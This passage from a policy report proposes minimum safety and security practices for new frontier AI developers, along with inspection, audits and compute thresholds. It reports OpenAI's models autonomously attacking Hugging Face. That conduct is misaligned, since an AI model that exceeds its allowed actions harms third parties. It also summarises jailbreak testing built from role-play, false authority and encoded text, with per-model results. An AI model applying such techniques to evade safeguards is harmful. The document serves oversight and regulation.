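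California could fix this without abandoning its approach. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and specifies that the "large" category should cover "well-resourced frontier developers". Revenue is a poor measure of resources at a company funded mainly by investment. However, the department can only recommend changes, which lawmakers would have to adopt. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, still lists the choice of which companies to cover among the state's design decisions.

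### Frontier models below the compute threshold

The compute threshold may soon be the bigger problem. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification that this figure includes training after the initial run, which SB 53 also counts. A reply to that post notes that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10^26 operations.

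Anthropic remains a large frontier developer under SB 53 as long as one of its models exceeds the compute threshold. But the law's framework and transparency duties apply only to models above that threshold, so Anthropic could legally have released most of its 2026 models without a transparency report, though it publishes such reports anyway. A newcomer that matched those models with the same amount of compute would not be a frontier developer.

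Later entrants benefit most because they can start with better methods. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2028, well below the threshold, and could do just as much harm. Retraining another developer's open-weight model can take even less compute. SB 53's definition of a developer seems to count only the compute a company itself uses, so a start-up could build on a very large model without becoming a frontier developer.

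DeepSeek's models of late 2025 fell below California's compute threshold, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), although in US government tests they were far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. By the usual rule of thumb, training its 2024 model, DeepSeek-V3, took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is also below the EU's threshold.

Thinking Machines' Inkling used an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 training operations, which is just above the EU's threshold and about a ninth of California's. The estimate is rough enough that the true figure could be below the EU's threshold.

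A fixed threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* mentions critics who expect developers to keep their compute just under the limit, or to structure their business to keep revenue under $500 million. A developer that stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 operations would lose almost no performance, and outsiders would find it hard to check the figure.

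### Three invented companies

Alder is an American start-up that has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and has no revenue. Birch, also American, earns $600 million a year, and its largest training run took 5 × 10^25 operations. Cedar is a Chinese company with $100 million in revenue. It trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, published the weights and runs a chatbot for the Chinese public.

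| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Basic duties, no fine | Nothing | Nothing |
| New York, from 2027 | Basic duties, no fine | Nothing | Nothing |
| EU | Full duties if it releases the model there | Full duties if it releases the model there | Full duties, plus a representative in the EU |
| China | Nothing unless it serves the public there | Nothing unless it serves the public there | Security assessment and registration for its chatbot |

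Alder has the most compute but very few obligations under state law. It would become a large developer the year after its revenue passed $500 million. If it keeps its model in-house until then, the EU rules won't apply to it.

Birch has enough revenue to count as large, but SB 53 applies the revenue test only to companies that exceed the compute threshold. Birch's model could be better than Alder's if its researchers are more efficient. In the EU, Birch could be fined up to about $18 million, or 3% of its revenue.

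Cedar can't avoid the EU's duties by releasing its model openly, because the AI Act exempts open models only from some paperwork, and not if they pose systemic risk. Cedar's maximum fine would be €15 million, more than a seventh of its revenue, because the Act sets the limit at €15 million or 3% of revenue, whichever is higher. The Commission would have difficulty collecting the fine from a company with no European assets, and it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

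If Cedar instead used 2 × 10^26 operations, it would have the same basic duties in New York as Alder. The RAISE Act covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, and it counts making a model available for copying as deployment. A download page open to New Yorkers would therefore probably be enough for the Act to apply. SB 53 has no similar clause about location, so its reach over foreign developers is less clear.

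### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals for regulating frontier AI that were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main check | Effect on a newcomer with a covered model |
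|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan, revised) | Independent verifiers, but no binding federal safety standards | In the July version, duties increase with the developer's size |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Approval before release, with tests by independent verifiers | It can't release even its first model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the company, and binding safety standards | It faces tests before it uses the model internally |

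Lawmakers changed their minds about small firms as they developed the FRONTIER Act. The June draft it was based on covered only developers with revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so Alder would have had no duties. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026), the July version instead tied coverage to spending on AI research and still exempted smaller innovators. That test fits new entrants much better, since a company with no revenue may still spend hundreds of millions of dollars on research.

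The July version of the bill has several tiers, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Every frontier developer would have to publish its risk assessments when it released a model, which SB 53 requires only of large developers. Only "very large" developers would need independent verification. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a year-long violation could cost $365 million, compared with $1 million in California. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte, who co-led the July version, hasn't formally backed the new one.

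The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require approval before release for a company's first model as well as its later ones. This would help with safety debt, since a new developer couldn't skip its final tests to meet a launch date. But it would do little to protect the weights during training, when thieves might already want them. It could also favour established developers, which have staff who know how to get a model approved. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

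The SAFE AI Act would constrain a company like Safe Superintelligence the most, because it would require tests before internal use, whether or not the developer sells anything. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, though liability is a weaker threat to a start-up that could spend its funding before a case reached court.

Its main weakness is the timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. A company founded the day the law passed and growing as fast as Mistral could reach the frontier before then.

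None of the three bills is close to becoming law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Any that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one, when Democrats will control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that voters appear to want action on AI, but that party leaders haven't settled how Congress will handle it and states may move faster.

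### Enforcement so far

Enforcement under these laws has barely begun. The RAISE Act isn't in force yet, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, as the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI is an established developer, so the case will be weak evidence of how the state treats new ones.

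The best-known official actions against a new entrant, California's order and the European Commission's proceedings over Grok's sexualised images, came under other, more general laws, and neither depended on how much compute Grok had used. These laws can apply to a new developer from its first day, but authorities can usually act only after the harm has happened.

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the safety incident reports it has reviewed. The figures will be anonymous and combined, so readers probably won't be able to compare new developers with old ones.

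### Should small firms be exempt?

SB 53's drafters wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and there are good reasons for that. A company of 30 people may need as many lawyers to comply as a company of 3,000. If the rules are too expensive for newcomers, they protect established developers from competition. A narrow law also lets a small regulator concentrate on a few companies. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports this approach but accepts that the definition of a frontier model needs work.

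A thief who steals a dangerous model from a company with no revenue can do as much damage as one who steals the same model from Google. SB 53 itself states that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

The cost argument is also weak for companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of that size costs about $140 million. Five people to write the framework, assess risks and file reports might cost $2 million a year, or 1.4% of the price of the run. Newer chips make the run cheaper, but a company that can afford it can almost certainly afford to comply, so the revenue threshold exempts companies that don't need the help.

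A training run at the EU's threshold would cost about $14 million, and five compliance staff would add 14% to that. This is a real burden for a start-up, so simpler procedures make more sense at this threshold. But a lighter reporting schedule is still easier to justify than an exemption from protecting the model's weights.

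## A minimum set of practices and how to verify it

A new developer doesn't need every protection on its first day, but most take months to set up, so minimum rules need a deadline for each practice. The natural deadlines are when a model becomes more valuable or more dangerous.

| Stage | What has to work by then | Why not later |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first large training run | A security lead and a safety lead, secret scanning, limited and logged access to weights, supplier checks, a public contact, a channel for staff concerns | The weights gain value during training, and nobody can recall a stolen copy |
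| Before wide internal use | Tests for dangerous abilities, limits on what the model can reach, a rehearsed incident plan, a way to stop the model quickly | A model can do damage from inside the company, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face |
| Before release | Outside testing, a published framework, a written decision by the safety lead | Users start looking for jailbreaks at once, and open weights can't be withdrawn |
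| After release | New tests after major changes, incident reports, repeated drills and supplier checks, a yearly audit | Staff, suppliers and attacks all change |

Wide internal use starts when people outside the team that built the model can use it, or when the model can act on company systems without someone approving each step. This stage is easy to overlook because it isn't public. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats internal use as a form of deployment and applies the same standards to it. In August 2026, OpenAI made a similar request, asking California to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

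### How an inspector can check each practice

A company could document all of these practices without following them. An inspector should ask to see each one work, on a day and in a case that the company didn't choose.

| Practice | Failure it answers | Proof to ask for | How it decays into paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and safety leads who can delay a release | Executives settle launches in a group chat | A launch that a lead delayed, or a rehearsal of one | The leads report to the person whose launch they would delay |
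| Scanning for secrets and replacing them | xAI's leaked key still worked 59 days after a warning | The inspector plants a harmless key and times how long it works | Staff close the alert and leave the key working |
| Limited, logged access to weights | Copies on laptops or with partners | A current list of copies and readers, and a failed attempt to export a dummy file | Nobody reads the logs, and temporary access becomes permanent |
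| Supplier checks | Intruders reached Mercor through free software | For a supplier the inspector picks, a list of its data and keys, and the time needed to cut it off | Suppliers fill in a questionnaire once |
| Rehearsed incident plan and public contact | Wiz couldn't find anyone to warn at DeepSeek | A surprise drill, and a test message to the contact | The team rehearses the same scenario every year, with notice |
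| Outside testing | Cheap jailbreaks that the developer missed | The testers' full report, with a list of what they couldn't see | The company picks the testers and the questions, then publishes a summary |
| Published framework | Limits that disappear between versions | Every past version, and a dated test result for each limit | "May" replaces "will" |
| Protected channel for staff concerns | An engineer says xAI fired him for raising safety concerns | Dates and outcomes of past reports, and a route around the employee's own manager | The managers whom staff complain about run the hotline |

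The two leads need a specific power as well as a title. ARI and Anthropic both propose that a framework name an officer responsible for carrying it out, and Anthropic would also require the company to confirm before deployment that it has carried out the framework. A company could satisfy either proposal by naming a manager who only writes the document. A stronger rule would let each lead delay a release for 14 days, after which only the board could overrule them, in writing. The time limit would prevent one person from blocking a product indefinitely, and the inspector could read the board's reasons.

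The public contact has to handle reports about the model as well as the servers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes the obstacles to reporting a jailbreak: each developer has a different channel, confidentiality agreements can stop researchers from publishing, and standard security programmes often exclude jailbreaks. Some researchers may not dare to report, since trying to get harmful answers breaks the developer's terms of use. A new developer can avoid most of these problems with a one-page policy that covers jailbreaks, sets a deadline for replies and protects people who report in good faith.

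The value of outside testing depends heavily on who controls the report. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 frameworks they scored promises to let outside testers write up their findings without interference. A contract can still give testers some protection. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. New developers should accept at least those terms. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to go further by embedding evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own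 risk teams.

A good written policy on staff concerns is little proof of how a company treats people who raise them. xAI's August 2025 framework scored 75% on this point in SaferAI's review because it promised to protect whistleblowers, and Devin Kim says xAI fired him the following month. Whether or not a court believes him, an inspector should ask what happened to the last few people who reported concerns through the company's channel. Anthropic's framework, which scored 90%, has two features worth copying: staff can report anonymously, and complaints about the officer in charge go to the board.

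Companies can weaken their frameworks just before the requirements take effect, as the AI Lab Watch post found Anthropic did with its security standard. One remedy is to hold a company to the version in force when it began training a model. The company could still change its rules, but the changes would apply only to later models.

Nobody seems to have published a price for each practice. The best evidence is OpenAI's description of the stronger security it added for training and testing models. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the company cited "substantial engineering work" and "great cost and delays to frontier research", and said the safeguards also use a meaningful amount of computing power. These safeguards are among the most expensive practices on the list, and OpenAI is one of the largest developers. Most of the practices needed before the first training run require little more than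 staff time.

### Evidence that developers can meet a minimum

FAR.AI built its Minimal Standard for Safeguards entirely from defences that some developers already use. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) defines the standard by the attacks a model should withstand. No known or easily found jailbreak of the kinds it lists should reliably produce usable help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons.

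The list has 67 building blocks, such as role-play, false claims of authority and encoded text, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester put together. Of the random combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tester's set had far more, with 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. None of the 1,500 was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so at least two developers could meet the standard in July 2026.

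Timm and colleagues also list the defences that would help the others:

- filters on what goes into a model and what comes out
- monitors that read its reasoning or its internal signals
- training that stops users from overriding the developer's instructions
- tests against combined attacks rather than single ones

The best safeguards seem to have taken more than a year of repeated improvement, which is a problem for a company that goes from founding to the frontier in less time. But newcomers can copy published methods, and individual gaps can close quickly. The expert's attacks exposed ten universal jailbreaks in biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other fields, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

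A model can pass these tests and still be insecure. They leave out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, and the automated grader missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people had checked. FAR.AI also tests models for developers before release, so it could gain work from a testing requirement. The tests are one group's standard, and GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that there is no agreed way to judge safeguards or compare them across models. An American standards committee is drafting a framework for frontier AI risk management, according to ANSI (2026). A law could refer to whichever standard is current rather than specify the tests itself.

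SaferAI's review offers similar evidence for written commitments. Stelling and colleagues combined the highest score any company achieved on each of their 65 criteria. A framework with every company's best provisions would score 54%, three times the median and well above the 34% scored by Anthropic, the top company.

| Group of criteria | Best provisions combined | Median of the 12 frameworks |
|---|---|---|
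| Governing the process | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing risks | 39% | 17% |
| Overall | 54% | 18% |

The gap is largest in governance. Banks, airlines and nuclear plants worked out the methods for this long ago, so AI companies could adopt them now. In risk analysis, even the best provisions combined score only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well.

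Good examples exist for most of the minimum set. G42 promises yearly outside audits, and Nvidia promises regular safety drills. Protection against theft has a combined score of 74%, compared with 40% for safeguards against misuse.

The 54% is evidence only of what companies have promised. No company has adopted all these provisions together, so nobody knows what the combination would cost or whether it would work. Companies outside the five leading developers have the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to keep them.

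### When the rules should start to apply

| Trigger | Advantage | Weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A company can estimate it before training | It misses efficient models | First training run |
| Funding or spending | It catches companies with no revenue | It also catches some companies with harmless models | First training run |
| Capability | It is closest to the actual danger | Developers often learn it only after training | Internal use and release |
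| Users | It tracks how many people a failure can reach | It misses models that a company keeps to itself | After release |

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report that preceded SB 53, recommends against using compute alone, though it finds compute the most attractive of the cost-based measures. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that none of the compute-based rules it compares attaches any duty to inference, the computing a model uses when it answers. Compute figures are also hard to trust, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' self-reported numbers.

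Capability tests can't trigger protection for the weights during training if the developer learns what the model can do only afterwards. One possible early signal is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further to write code or follow instructions. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but he also sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Such a limit would catch an efficient newcomer that stayed below a compute threshold, but it would miss a company that took a mediocre base model and improved it greatly in later training.

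ARI would cover only developers that both have a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. This closes the revenue gap in California's law. Alder, the invented start-up with no revenue and a model trained on 2 × 10^26 operations, would be covered in the year of its training run, which would cost about $280 million at $2 per chip-hour. Birch would still have no duties, because its run of 5 × 10^25 operations is below the compute threshold. If either condition were enough, the rules would cover Birch once its training spending for the year reached $100 million.

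The early practices cost little, so they can be required at a low threshold. A reasonable starting point would be a planned training run above 10^25 operations or a training budget above $100 million, whichever comes first. Outside testing costs more, so requiring it could depend on what the company's own tests find. A large number of users is a good reason to require faster incident response, as Grok's failures on X showed, but waiting until then to require protection for the weights would be far too late.

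### A provisional period that ends with an audit

A new developer could have provisional status until it passed an audit, and would need an inspector's approval before each stage until then.

How much an audit can verify depends on the auditor's access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out significant deception at level 4, but levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 soon for the companies closest to the state of the art. Leaving provisional status should require level 2, because an auditor who has to take the company's word can't tell whether its controls work.

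ARI says an audit should assess separately whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. A company that perfectly follows a weak framework would pass only the first test. ARI would let accredited private firms help check compliance but reserve judgment of the framework itself for the government. It sees no healthy market for private verification today, so government examiners would do all the work at first. In the last phase of its plan, each developer would choose one private verifier for each kind of risk and the government would assign another, making it harder for developers to shop for a lenient one.

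A developer that passes should not keep that status permanently. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire when their main assumptions no longer hold, which could happen within weeks at a fast-growing company. A rule could return any developer to provisional status if its staff or computing power tripled in a year. Several established companies would have met that condition.

### A schedule for a company of 150

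Dogwood is a hypothetical start-up with 150 employees. It plans to start training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on 1 June 2027 and to release it on 30 November.

| Date | Step | What the inspector sees |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The board appoints a security lead and a safety lead, each with the power to delay a release | The board's minutes |
| 1 February | Secret scanning covers all code, and the public contact and staff channel open | A planted key stops working within an hour |
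| 1 March | Dogwood finishes its supplier list and starts work on filters for the future model | Staff cut off one supplier as a test |
| 5 April | Storage for the weights is ready: 12 people have access, and every export needs two approvals | The system refuses to export a dummy file |
| 3 May | Inspection before training | Any faults, with four weeks left to fix them |
| 1 June | Training starts, and Dogwood files the risk limits in its framework | A dated copy |
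| 1 September | Training ends, and 20 testers use the model on isolated machines | A result for each limit filed in June |
| 19 September | Surprise drill at 2 a.m. on a Sunday | The time until someone responds |
| 27 September | All staff may use the model | Logs of the model's actions and a test of the off switch |
| 4 October to 5 November | Outside testers attack the model | Their full report |
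| 12 November | Dogwood publishes its framework, and the safety lead decides on release | The decision, with reasons |
| 30 November | Release | Dogwood's contact list for incidents |
| May 2028 | Audit to end the provisional period | Six months of real incidents and fixes |

The January date depends on Dogwood already employing two suitable people. It would also need perhaps eight more for security and safety work. Ten people are about 7% of its staff. At $400,000 each, they would cost $4 million a year, or 1.4% of the roughly $280 million for the training run. Outside tests and the audit would cost extra.

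Delay could cost much more than staff. Dogwood's training run uses about $3 million of rented computing power a day. If the inspector finds a fault on 3 May that takes three weeks to fix, the work is finished before training starts. If the inspector finds the same fault on 24 May, the chips sit idle for 13 days at a cost of about $39 million, nearly ten years' pay for the whole team. Managers facing that cost would probably try to argue the fault away, so inspecting early is cheaper and makes it easier to deal with faults honestly.

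The release date is the weakest part of the plan. By 30 November, Dogwood will have spent only nine months on its safeguards, while the best ones that FAR.AI tested took a year or more to develop. If the outside testers find a universal jailbreak in late October and the fix takes ten weeks, the release moves to January. Dogwood shouldn't announce a date to customers before the testers have reported.

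### Objections to minimum rules

Rules can protect established companies from competition. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, as arguing that OpenAI's proposals for California could create a "moat" by raising costs for smaller developers. OpenAI made the same argument in 2025, when it was lobbying against state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." It is reasonable to be suspicious of a company that starts supporting regulation once it can afford to comply. But Kimura accepts that the protections may be needed anyway, and the basic ones would use little of Dogwood's budget.

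Without a published list of requirements, a newcomer may still face rules. According to ARI, the Trump administration already regularly prevents frontier releases based on unspecified criteria. A start-up can plan for published requirements more easily than for unspecified ones.

Another objection is that established developers fail too. OpenAI had a framework, an advisory group and a security team in July 2026, and its models still broke into Hugging Face. The minimum set should therefore apply to all developers, not just new ones, with closer inspection of those that haven't yet passed an audit. Regulators would also have to update it regularly. KQED reported that the attack was one of the first publicly disclosed cases of frontier models attacking another company on their own, so a minimum set written a year earlier might well have missed the danger.

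Companies might also move abroad to avoid the rules. Moving wouldn't exempt a company that wants American or European customers if the rules apply to everything sold in those markets. Governments could also enforce the rules by controlling the supply of chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that only developers who submit to oversight should be able to gather the computing power for frontier training. Neither approach does much about a company that trains on its own chips in an uncooperative country and posts the weights online. The objection that companies might move is therefore partly right, which is a reason to keep the burden low and seek international agreement.

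FAR.AI's standard is hard to apply to open-weight models, because most of the defences it includes don't come with the downloaded weights. Regulators who enforced it strictly after release would in effect ban powerful open models, but if they exempted those models, any developer could avoid the standard by publishing its weights. A fairer test is to have outside testers examine the model with its safeguards removed, since users can remove them. If the model is acceptable in that state, the developer can publish the weights. Otherwise, it can offer the model only as a service.

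The most serious objection concerns fining developers for breaking their own frameworks. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for models with high cyber risk, and OpenAI had rated this model high. But the company argued that the safeguards applied only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied any violation and called its own wording "ambiguous", though critics thought it was clear.

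The dispute shows why a lawyer would recommend vague promises. Suppose one company promises a bioweapons test within 30 days of training and runs it on day 32, while another promises tests "as appropriate" and runs none. Only the first has clearly broken its framework, so only the first risks the fine of up to $1 million.

The remedy is to also fine companies that fall short of a common minimum. ARI would have regulators set standards for every framework, with limits stated in terms of a model's behaviour or its test results. Regulators could raise the standards but not lower them below the level of protection already reached. A company would gain nothing by writing "as appropriate" in its framework, because an inspector would reject it. Regulators could also write bad standards, but those standards would be public.

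### Pressure from cloud providers, insurers and investors

Until Congress passes a law, much of the pressure on new developers has to come from the companies that deal with them. Experience elsewhere suggests this won't be enough. RAND studied security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that the bodies responsible for the rules had concluded that market forces alone wouldn't produce adequate safeguards.

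Cloud providers are in the best position to act early. Dogwood would need about 63,000 chips for three months, and any provider would notice an order of that size. The provider could ask for proof of the first-stage practices before the rental starts, when they should already be in place. America's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, showed that cloud providers can feasibly report large training runs, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, though nobody has tested that reporting against developers trying to evade it. A developer can split a run between providers or build its own data centre, as xAI did. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also build AI models, so start-ups may not want to show them their security plans.

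Insurers could demand an audit before they sell a policy. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from existing policies, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to carry explicit cover. Insurance would probably work better for security debt than for safety debt, because insurers have plenty of data on stolen passwords and customer records but none on AI-assisted bioweapons, whose damage could exceed any policy. Governments can also set conditions as customers, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests making FAR.AI's standard a requirement for public contracts.

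Investors had their best-known opportunity in May 2026, when SpaceX, which owns xAI, was preparing to go public. Two former OpenAI employees, Steven Adler and Page Hedley, and several AI safety non-profits published a letter warning investors about "unpriced risks" at xAI. They wanted SpaceX to disclose whether xAI would keep building frontier models, which had become unclear after SpaceX agreed to sell much of its computing capacity to Anthropic. If so, they wanted xAI to publish a safety and governance plan. Hedley told WIRED that xAI had the worst safety practices "nearly across the board". In the letter, they also credited xAI with some improvements, such as expanding an agreement to let the US government test its models before release.

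That month, the heads of public pension funds in New York and California, which manage more than $1 trillion, also wrote to SpaceX about the share sale (Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, 2026, *Letter to SpaceX re*).

SpaceX warned investors that investigations into xAI over sexual abuse imagery could make it lose access to some markets, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access*, but companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The shares went on sale on 12 June and raised $75 billion, Bloomberg Government reported, which was reportedly the most SpaceX had hoped for. The shareholder group's complaint about omissions in the filing came four days later, too late to affect the sale.

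The letter may have influenced some investors, but it had no visible effect on the amount raised. Investors also had little power in this case, because anyone who wanted a share of SpaceX's rocket business had to buy a share of xAI too. They have more power in a private funding round, when a start-up such as Reflection needs billions of dollars from a few backers before it has released anything. A lead investor could make part of the money conditional on the first-stage inspection.
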